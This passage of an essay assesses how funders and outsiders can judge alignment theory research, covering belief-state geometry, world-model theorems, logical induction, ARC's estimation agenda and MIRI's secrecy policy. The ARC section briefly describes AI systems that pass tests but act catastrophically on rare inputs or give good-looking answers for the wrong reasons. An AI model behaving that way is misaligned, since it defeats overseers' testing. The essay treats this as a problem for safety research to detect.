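They then tried a source with 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-symbol predictions. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31. With this source, they found the pattern only after combining all the network's layers, which made a match easier to find. The theory doesn't specify which layers should represent the belief states, though the researchers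 had a sensible explanation for why the last layer could lose them.

The prediction could have failed, because someone had built a network by hand that solves the same task perfectly without storing its beliefs in this simple form. But the sources had only three to five hidden states, and the experiment didn't show that the trained network used the beliefs it stored.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of both problems. They gave six openly available language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. The models had never trained on this task, yet the researchers could read the belief states from the models' internal activity with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. They then overwrote the part of the activity that held the belief. The models' predictions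 stayed about as good when the researchers wrote in the right belief, but became much worse when they wrote in an unrelated one.

The researchers had chosen sources that the models could already predict well, so the experiment doesn't show how common such beliefs are. The strings were also still artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) had objected to this in the earlier work, because a transformer that can track beliefs in a toy language may not do so in English.

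A result from Google DeepMind is closer to the subject of agent foundations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. It also shows how to extract that knowledge from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

Suppose a robot's steps on an icy floor succeed 70% of the time. A researcher gives it the task of pressing a red or blue button and then taking 100 steps. It wins with red if at most 60 steps succeed, and with blue if more than 60 do. A competent robot presses blue. If the researcher raises the threshold to 80, it presses red. It switches at a threshold close to 70, so the researcher can infer the success rate from its choices. Repeating this for every situation and action produces a model of the robot's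 world.

The theorem limits how wrong the recovered probability can be:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here p is the true probability and n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent's chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is 50% and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for an agent that can handle 51 steps, and about 3 points for one that can handle 501.

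Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

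Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of their surroundings, and showed that a smaller set of goals is enough. But according to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if an agent isn't competent across the whole range of goals, its behavior isn't generally enough to recover every detail of its environment. This limit matters for real AI systems, which are usually good at some things and bad at others.

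Neither line of research takes much of its theory from agent foundations. Shai and colleagues drew on computational mechanics and cite nothing by MIRI. They do have ties to the alignment community. Two of them worked at PIBBSS, an organization that brings people from other sciences into AI safety, and the follow-up *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) acknowledges support from PIBBSS and Open Philanthropy.

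The DeepMind paper draws a little on a 2021 discussion by Wentworth, which it cites when explaining the limits of an influential theorem from 1970. The theorem supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues explain that it shows much less, since the "model" could consist of doing the same thing in every situation. More of the influence has gone the other way, from the paper to agent foundations, because Cifuentes works at Dovetail, Altair's agent foundations group.

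These results therefore can't count as successes for MIRI's agenda. They do show that people can derive checkable claims about real networks from theories of ideal predictors and agents, which makes it harder to excuse a theory of agency that yields no such claims. But even a successful prediction is little evidence about safety by itself, because we can know that a system has an accurate model of the world without knowing what it will try to do with that model.

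### Use by researchers with no tie to the authors

People who owe an author nothing usually adopt an idea only if it helps them, so their use of it is good evidence that the idea is worth something. If they use it to build or test AI systems, that is also evidence about safety. But researchers sometimes cite papers out of politeness, and they may use an idea for a purpose its inventor didn't intend, as mathematicians did with Kelvin's vortex atoms.

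It can also be hard to tell who is independent. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers worked on both the original belief-state paper and the later one by Balcells and colleagues, which a reader could mistake for independent confirmation. Cifuentes's extension of the DeepMind theorem is more clearly independent, since he had a different employer and funder.

Theorists have kept referring to logical induction in the ten years since it was introduced. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* discusses it as a way to price claims that nobody will ever settle. In an ordinary market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence, shares in unprovable sentences would be worthless. In Garrabrant's version, traders also value a share by the ways the unproved sentences could still turn out without contradiction, so an unprovable sentence can have a sensible price. The prices of a sentence and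 its denial should add up to a dollar.

Levine has found another use for logical induction, at least in theory. A program interacting with an unfamiliar program may not be able to prove whether the other will cooperate, but it could still assign a probability to it. Logical induction gives a precise account of how that probability should change as the program keeps searching for a proof. Researchers still cite MIRI's other results too. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction and several other MIRI papers, including the one on the grain of truth problem.

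Some of the people who know logical induction best have taken a different approach. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also deals with quantities that nobody has calculated exactly. A logical inductor relies on whichever methods have predicted well so far, whereas the paper studies how to estimate an answer from arguments about the particular problem. It builds on work by Christiano, who had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy.

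This is a respectable record for theory, and it fits the view that logical induction was a real advance on logical uncertainty. But none of these works uses it to build or test an AI system, and several come from people already interested in alignment. Its influence so far provides little evidence on whether logical induction helps make AI safe.

### Prizes and payment after the fact

An organization can precisely state the problems it thinks are important and offer money for solutions. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, if it ever had more money than its research needed. Outsiders winning such prizes would show that people without years in the field can contribute, and good researchers failing after years of trying would show that the problems were hard.

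Prizes work best when the problem is exact enough that the judge has little to decide. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Its rules require a solution to be published and to hold up among mathematicians for two years. A question about agents in Levine's survey would also suit a prize. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Levine asks how long the shortest proof of P can be, compared with the proof of the if-then statement. A competitor could submit an answer in Lean, and the judge would only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question.

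But a prize of this kind rewards only the answer and doesn't show whether the question was worth asking. Now that AI systems can solve hard problems, a quick solution may mainly show that the solver had access to a strong model.

In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky suggested that funders credibly promise large payments to anyone who turns out to have done good work, and keep those payments separate from funding for people who might do good work later. Researchers could then choose their own questions, and funders wouldn't have to guess in advance who is talented.

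Somebody would still have to decide which work was good, and Yudkowsky trusts neither the field nor its funders to do this, so on his view the promise is only as good as the judge. Waiting helps if evidence arrives in the meantime. A judge in ten years could see whether anyone had used an idea, or whether its predictions had come true. But the most important evidence, whether an idea helped people align a very powerful AI, might come too late to use.

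If the best ideas look obvious in hindsight, a judge who waits ten years may also decide that the winning idea was too simple to deserve much. A funder could guard against this by asking a range of experts to write down what they believe about a problem today, then comparing their answers with what everyone takes for granted later. It could also announce what evidence it would accept, such as successful use by two unconnected teams. Without rules like these, outsiders would mainly learn from a payment what the funder's favorite advisers thought.

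### Teaching tests

If one person can pass deconfusion on to another, as Soares says, researchers could test for it directly by giving newcomers some questions, letting them study the field's work for a few weeks, and then asking them similar questions. The grader should be someone who didn't teach them and doesn't know which answers they gave before studying.

A good question for students, based on the cooperating programs, is how to write a program that cooperates with copies of itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but that no opponent can exploit. Many students would probably suggest a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Levine calls this CliqueBot and points out that it defects even against a program that does exactly the same thing but has an extra space in its code.

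A student who has learned the theory can explain why two copies of FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, don't get stuck waiting for each other. If there is a proof of the sentence "both cooperate", each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. The formal system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the sentence itself, so both programs cooperate. The student couldn't have explained this before learning the theory, and a grader can check the explanation without caring about AI risk.

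Students might learn only to talk like their teachers. A course in astrology would also improve its students' answers to questions about astrology. Graders should therefore use questions whose answers people outside the field accept, and compare the students with a group who spent the same time on ordinary logic and game theory. Asking about a new problem, such as finding the flaw in an unfamiliar proposal for an off switch, would be even more informative. If the agent foundations students did much better, that would be good evidence that the work had made them less confused about something real.

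Nobody seems to have run a test like this. Dewey's 2016 write-up was only a rough version. Levine's survey could serve as course material, since he wrote it for mathematicians with no experience in AI safety, but a clear explanation isn't evidence that readers have learned from it. A proper test would take few resources compared with a year of research. It would mainly provide evidence on whether the work advances MIRI's goal of deconfusion, since less confused students could still be unable to make an AI system safe.

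### Agendas with concrete targets

Researchers can also say in advance what they hope to achieve and what failure would look like. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, does theoretical alignment work with a different agenda from MIRI's. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in 2026, is one of its researchers' personal account of that work.

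ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. The usual method is to test the system on many inputs and assume it behaves similarly on the rest. This is dangerous if the system behaves well in tests but badly on one rare input. ARC instead looks for "mechanistic" estimates, which are based on how the system works and don't rely on untested cases resembling tested ones.

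The account illustrates the difference with an example about prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the roughly one billion numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. They test 1,000 and find that 530 do, so sampling gives an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that about half of all numbers do and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. The 30 cases above the expected 500 therefore don't change its estimate for the untested numbers, and the overall estimate stays at almost exactly 50%. That is much closer to the truth here, but it depends on the presumption being right. If it were wrong, ARC would expect there to be a reason, and someone could improve the estimate by supplying it.

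ARC's main target is the Matching Sampling Principle, the claim that for every type of computation, some mechanistic method can estimate the average behavior over random examples of that type at least as well as sampling does. ARC's researchers have already beaten sampling for one simple kind of neural network. One suggestion is to give other cases to academics, with one working on transformers and another on a physics problem.

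Outsiders can easily check progress on this target by giving both methods the same computing time and seeing which has the smaller error. They don't need research taste or sympathy for ARC's worldview to do this. Academics can also contribute to the target without first accepting the whole agenda.

It is much harder to check whether pursuing the target will lead to useful results. ARC's success so far concerns networks with random weights, but the networks people worry about are heavily trained. To deal with those, ARC needs to identify the structure that training adds and feed it into the estimator. According to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type. Good toy examples would be a huge win, it adds, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

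Critics can hold ARC to that admission, although it would be more useful with a date. The account states other gaps just as openly. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". It also hopes to detect when a model gives good-looking answers for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated that hope as an exact conjecture, and the writer can't explain how the detection would work.

Concrete targets can also mislead, as Wentworth feared, because researchers may spend more and more time on the parts of an agenda where they can show results and neglect the parts that determine whether it works. According to ARC's account, its researchers have recently spent very little time on what they would align an AI to. Readers can see this imbalance because the account lists the whole plan alongside the successes. An organization that published only its estimator results would look more successful, but outsiders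 couldn't see which parts of its plan it had neglected.

### How logical induction scores

Logical induction is well supported by proofs and has attracted some independent interest, but most of the other evidence is missing. MIRI had named logical uncertainty as an open problem before Garrabrant's result but hadn't given outsiders a fixed target to compare the result with.

Researchers could try to draw a prediction from the theory of logical induction. They could choose programs that take a long time to run and ask a language model, at several stages of its training, how likely each program is to output 3 and how likely it is to output 4. If the model were learning as a logical inductor does, the two probabilities should stop adding up to more than 100% before the model could work out the outputs. But the theory's guarantees apply only in the long run, so a model that kept making the mistake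 wouldn't refute the theory. Other theories of learning might also predict the same improvement.

Open Philanthropy's larger grant in 2017 was something like a payment after the fact for logical induction, though with an anonymous judge.

| Kind of evidence | What logical induction has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Full proofs, public since 2016 | Strong |
| Predictions about trained networks | No well-known test on a real network | Missing |
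| Use by strangers | Continuing interest from theorists, but no known use in building or testing AI | Moderate |
| Prizes or later payment | A grant that rested partly on one anonymous review | Weak |
| Teaching tests | Clear explanations, but no scored test of what readers learn | Missing |
| Concrete targets | A problem named in advance, without an exact standard for solving it | Partial |

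## How funders answered requests for trust

Outsiders can judge logical induction on all these counts because MIRI published it. In November 2018 Nate Soares explained that MIRI would keep most of its future results private. He called this research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would release a result only if someone decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Donors who wanted to support this research would have to rely mostly on MIRI's word that it was going well.

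### What MIRI asked donors to accept

MIRI kept studying agent foundations, but from 2017 its largest effort was a new line of research that used software to test its ideas. Engineers train most current AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's internal numbers to improve its answers. Nobody fully understands what the resulting numbers do. MIRI hoped to find another way to build capable systems, one that would let people follow their reasoning from the start. Soares said the new research attacked the old problem from new angles, and that anyone who wasn't excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited about the new work either.

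Soares favored secrecy partly for the sake of speed. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to strangers takes time. Researchers also give a surprising amount of attention to how their work will look to other people. Soares didn't think outsiders would lose much, because he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the reasons for them.

Soares also worried that MIRI might help people build powerful AI sooner, and he used two pieces of mathematics to explain why. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of one rounded value. This makes errors visible but never makes a calculation faster, so publishing a discovery like it would be safe. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether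 MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He and his colleagues had noticed that they avoided ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing.

These are reasonable grounds for not publishing, but weaker grounds for keeping the work from a donor's expert. Showing it to one reviewer who has promised confidentiality is much less dangerous than publishing it, and takes less time than writing it up for the public. MIRI had already done this in 2016, when it showed logical induction to Christiano and Dewey in confidence.

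Soares expected that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, bring it less useful criticism, and deprive researchers elsewhere of its insights. Donors would also find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their support. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because money was less of a constraint than it had been. He also said he was describing what he believed, not necessarily why, and wasn't offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position. This was candid, but it gave donors little to evaluate besides Soares himself.

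Funders got one forecast they could check later. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually lead to a way to attack all the basic problems of alignment.

### A donor who tried to compare charities

A donor writing as Larks published a long annual comparison of AI safety organizations. Larks read their papers and compared each organization's output with its budget, much as a financial analyst compares companies. The method hardly worked for MIRI in 2018, because MIRI had published almost nothing apart from a few essays.

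Larks found this awkward because refusing to fund secret research would push organizations to reveal dangerous ideas for money, but funding anyone who said their work was important and had to stay secret would invite charlatans. An honest organization might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its researchers enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Larks accepted that MIRI's researchers were intelligent, which made it more likely that they at least thought their work was important. But Larks added that talented groups had spent years on pointless work in isolation before.

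Larks suggested that the largest donors could read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else, but hadn't heard of MIRI having such an arrangement. Larks also suggested funding only people whose moral code donors understood and trusted completely, but didn't think that MIRI, or many other organizations, met this standard.

The policy also reversed the usual order in which a charity finds donors. Larks thought new organizations should get money from people who know them well, and older ones could turn to a wider public because anyone can examine their record. MIRI was almost twenty years old and had a record, but it was now asking for the kind of trust people usually give to a friend's startup.

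In reply to a later comparison, a researcher whom MIRI funded said that donors could still judge an organization by its public output, even if it kept other work secret. Donors do something similar when they ignore how much a charity spends on management and look at what it achieves in total. Judging by public output is workable and protects donors from charlatans. But it treats private research as worthless, so donors who follow this rule will give too little to an organization whose best work really has to stay secret.

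By the end of 2019, MIRI had admitted that its progress was slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that such reports mostly reflect how much an organization likes to promote itself. One reader disagreed, because self-promotion doesn't easily explain a somewhat negative report. The reader added that without these reports, outsiders might suddenly learn that MIRI had for years considered its research doomed. The reader's argument was stronger, because people have little reason to invent bad news about their own work, and within about a year the news was much worse.

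### What a MIRI researcher thought of the bargain

In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, who split his time between MIRI's private research and its recruiting and outreach, answered questions from the public in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He spoke for himself, not for MIRI.

Someone asked whether secrecy would make the research worse by cutting it off from criticism. Shlegeris was more concerned about losing the opinions of the few outsiders who would have engaged deeply, such as Christiano, who had contributed significantly to MIRI's research. He wasn't worried about losing the opinions of the rest, and he said MIRI hadn't changed its strategy much even after talking to people like Christiano. Alignment researchers, unlike physicists, have no long tradition of learning which kinds of argument go wrong. Shlegeris thought groups with different intuitions might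 as well work separately for a while and hope that some of them would make progress that persuaded the others.

He admitted that by engaging less with critics, MIRI was probably increasing the chance that it was "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking.

The fact that criticism had rarely changed MIRI's strategy is a poor reason to do without it. The critics may have had nothing useful to offer, or MIRI's leaders may have been hard to persuade, and an outsider could not tell which. The hope that some group would eventually persuade the rest is a better defense, because it implies that secrecy should end at some point and that others will then judge the results.

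Shlegeris was also asked whether the policy had reduced donations. He couldn't see a clear effect, which surprised him because he had expected more people to stop giving. His colleague Rob Bensinger said that MIRI had announced the policy in April 2017, well before Soares explained it at length, and then received significantly more money that year than before. But Bensinger noted that cryptocurrency prices had risen sharply in 2017 and that MIRI had recently hired someone to work on fundraising. Larks had also believed in 2017 that MIRI's secret research would mostly be in addition to its existing programs, and realized only later how much MIRI would keep private. The donations are therefore weak evidence that donors had considered the policy and accepted it.

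Shlegeris said that MIRI "looks kind of crankish from the outside" and that newcomers were right to be more skeptical because of it. In its favor, MIRI had been writing about AI safety since the early 2000s, and many smart people had since come to agree that the problem was real. But it wasn't obvious to him that anyone should therefore trust MIRI about which research was promising.

By his own account, he joined MIRI without a strong understanding of why its research made sense. He had read a lot about its approach, but thought he "did a pretty bad job of thinking about all this". He joined mainly because Soares and Yudkowsky had impressed him and because he thought his skills suited MIRI. He presumably understood much more by 2019. Still, a donor reassured that a dozen capable people had chosen to work at MIRI would have been counting at least one who had started out by trusting those two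 leaders.

### How Open Philanthropy set its grants

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money three months after Soares explained the policy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), the grant was $2,652,500 over two years, including an addition made that November, and supplemented the three-year grant from 2017. A committee had decided the amount. Open Philanthropy published no new assessment of the research and wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

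Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organizations concerned. Members read material the organizations had submitted and met to discuss it. Each member then divided a fixed budget among several organizations, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged their allocations.

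It chose averages over majority votes to leave room for individual judgment. Suppose four of five members would give an organization nothing and the fifth would give it $5 million. A majority vote would produce no grant, but the average is $1 million. This suits research that few people can assess, because one member who sees promise in it can get it funded. But a member who is merely fond of the organization can also get it funded, and readers can't tell from the published figure which of these happened.

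Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had particular difficulty understanding these organizations well enough to provide sufficient oversight, given how much of their money it supplied. It also thought individual donors sometimes believed its investigations were deeper than they were. Donors who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did were therefore relying on scrutiny that Open Philanthropy itself considered inadequate.

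The next year Open Philanthropy, MIRI's main funder, recommended a much larger grant of $7,703,750, so secrecy had evidently not deterred it. In February 2022 it closed the committee and gave the committee's work to two of its regular teams.

### What came of the private research

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Two years earlier, he and his colleagues hadn't expected the research to end soon. In December 2019, MIRI still felt that it was making "steady progress", although it was disappointed by the concrete results.

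Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because it thought AI might become dangerous before such slow work could produce results, so it preferred to look for something more promising. Several people, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported briefly that the research had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling it back.

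This was not a judgment on agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support. The public work it found most interesting that year included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. It also included Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners who may not have the truth among the possibilities they consider. But the failed project is indirect evidence about agent foundations, because much the same people chose both, using the same sense of which ideas were promising, and they were wrong about how long the failed project would last.

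The announcement gave donors good reason to trust MIRI's honesty. MIRI had admitted failure without being forced to, in a year when it spent slightly more than $7.4 million. It also held no formal fundraiser that winter, because its plans weren't yet solid enough to make a case for. But donors learned much less about MIRI's judgment. They couldn't see what it had tried, so they couldn't tell whether a competent critic would have spotted the flaw in 2018 or whether the idea was good but happened not to work. They also couldn't tell whether secrecy had prevented any harm, because nobody outside MIRI knew what there was to misuse.

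Donors couldn't make up for this by reading MIRI's publications, because MIRI warned that its public work didn't represent its research as a whole.

The same difficulty came up in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, where somebody asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organizations. One employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" that had produced a lot of good research. The employee also thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet", although essentially nothing came of it. The employee may be right about the bet. A bet with a 10% chance of success will usually fail, so a failure shows very little about whether it was wise. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how likely success looked at the time, and only people who had seen the project could tell them.

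### When a small chance of great value is enough

An invented example shows when a funder should back research it can't evaluate. A group asks for $1 million and says its work is too subtle to explain and too dangerous to publish. The funder believes the group has a 10% chance of producing something worth $50 million and will otherwise produce nothing. The funder's best ordinary grants do about $2 million worth of good per $1 million spent.

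expected value = 10% × $50 million = $5 million

The funder should make the grant. It will probably get nothing for its money, but grants like this one do better on average than its ordinary grants.

The calculation depends on the 10% figure. If the funder based that figure on what it knows about this particular group, such as its earlier results, it may be about right. If the funder based it on the appeal itself, the figure is unreliable, because anyone can make the same appeal. Suppose that 19 other groups, whose research is worthless, hear about the grant and ask for $1 million in the same words, and the funder can't tell the 20 groups apart. A grant to any one of them then has a 10% ÷ 20 = 0.5% chance of success and an expected value of $250,000, which is far worse than an ordinary grant. For the appeal to be worth answering, at least 40% of the groups making it would have to be as good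 as the original one.

Applicants can also exaggerate the value of success. If they all claimed it would be worth $500 million, the expected value would rise to $2.5 million, and the funder would again be making grants because of a number the applicants had made up. So the funder needs its own estimate of that value.

A funder can do better by paying a reviewer to read the research in confidence. Suppose the reviewer approves of the real group's work 80% of the time and of each imitator's work 10% of the time. The table again uses the original prize of $50 million and leaves out the cost of the reviews.

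| Situation | Chance that a funded group is the real one | Expected value of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only the real group applies | 100% | $5 million |
| All 20 apply, with no review | 5% | $0.25 million |
| All 20 apply, and one reviewer approves | about 30% | about $1.5 million |
| All 20 apply, and two reviewers approve | about 77% | about $3.9 million |

One reviewer makes a grant about six times as valuable, but still less valuable than an ordinary grant. Two reviewers are enough to close that gap if they judge independently. If the second always agrees with the first, the funder is back at 30%, the same as with one reviewer.

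MIRI in 2019 was in a much better position than one of these 20 groups. It had published logical induction, and a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy trusted had praised it highly. Few imitators could have matched that. But this evidence was all about MIRI's public work. To apply it to the private project, a donor had to assume that the people who had been right about logical uncertainty would also be right about how to replace gradient descent.

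### Who pays for alignment theory now

MIRI no longer has an agent foundations team, so funders who want to support this research have to look for independent researchers and small groups. Some funders now also publish a list of problems in alignment theory and invite people to propose work on them.

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and planned to spend about $40 million. Most involved experiments on existing kinds of models. A few were theoretical, including one on using a model's internal workings to estimate how often it will misbehave, which is close to what ARC is trying to do.

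The UK's AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. It described many of the research problems in the terms of established fields, including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and hoped to attract researchers from those fields who had never worked on alignment.

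Both programs show how a funder can support theory in a way that requires little trust, though neither was set up specifically for agent foundations. The funder explains why a problem matters, and applicants have to explain only how they would make progress on it. Specialists in complexity theory can then judge a proposal in complexity theory, whatever they think about AI risk. This wouldn't suit every theorist. Someone who has noticed a confusion that nobody else has described, as Garrabrant did with the two ways of reasoning about mathematics, might find no category to apply under.

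Other funders leave more to personal judgment. The Long-Term Future Fund makes fairly small grants, often to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several recommenders to evaluate applicants and deliberately lets one recommender's enthusiasm count for a lot. In 2020, MIRI reported receiving $903,000 from the fund, $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy provided more than two thirds of that money, so MIRI depended heavily on what a few people thought of it.

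### How well the methods work

Donors who defer to insiders spend almost nothing on evaluation and benefit from knowledge that nobody else has. MIRI's private research is the clearest public case of how this can turn out. The people closest to the project were sincere and well informed, but they were wrong about its prospects, and they were the first to say so. A donor who deferred to them would have backed the project in 2018 and stopped at the end of 2020. Deferring can work reasonably well if the insiders are honest, but it leaves them to decide when to stop, and people are often slow to give up on their own ideas.

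Trusted intermediaries help most when they know something that the donor doesn't. Open Philanthropy's committee partly met this condition because its members knew the organizations and read their submissions. But Open Philanthropy called them a "small set of close-in people", and people who move in the same circles tend to hear the same rumors and admire the same researchers. Averaging their votes removes some individual quirks but not a shared opinion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's approach can more easily support research that only one recommender appreciates, so it depends more on choosing good recommenders.

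Small grants limit how much a funder can lose, but they don't turn a bad bet into a good one. A grant of $100,000 to one of the 20 groups costs a tenth as much as a grant of $1 million and probably has about a tenth of the expected value. The advantage of a small grant is that the funder can see what the research produces before deciding whether to give more. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant in 2016 kept MIRI's largest funder involved for a year, and by the end of that year an expert could read a finished paper on logical induction. A small grant for secret research doesn't offer the same advantage, because a year later the funder may have nothing new to look at.

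Track records are hard to fake, and Larks was right to build the yearly comparisons around them. They are most useful when the new work resembles the old. MIRI had a good record of noticing problems and a few theorems that specialists admired, but it had no record of designing new kinds of AI system. After it decided to stop publishing, its record could grow only very slowly. By 2021, funders knew more about MIRI's candor than they had in 2018, but hardly more about the quality of its research.

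Funders could have avoided some of this by asking for outside review. Review is slow and expensive, and Open Philanthropy's experience in 2016 shows that reviewers can miss why a question matters. But it doesn't require publication, and it is the only one of these methods that produces evidence about the research itself. For example, a funder could have asked two people who didn't work together to read MIRI's private research each year and report only whether they would continue it. MIRI might have refused, or the reviewers might have been as wrong as MIRI was. Larks hadn't heard of any such arrangement, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention one when it announced its 2019 grant.
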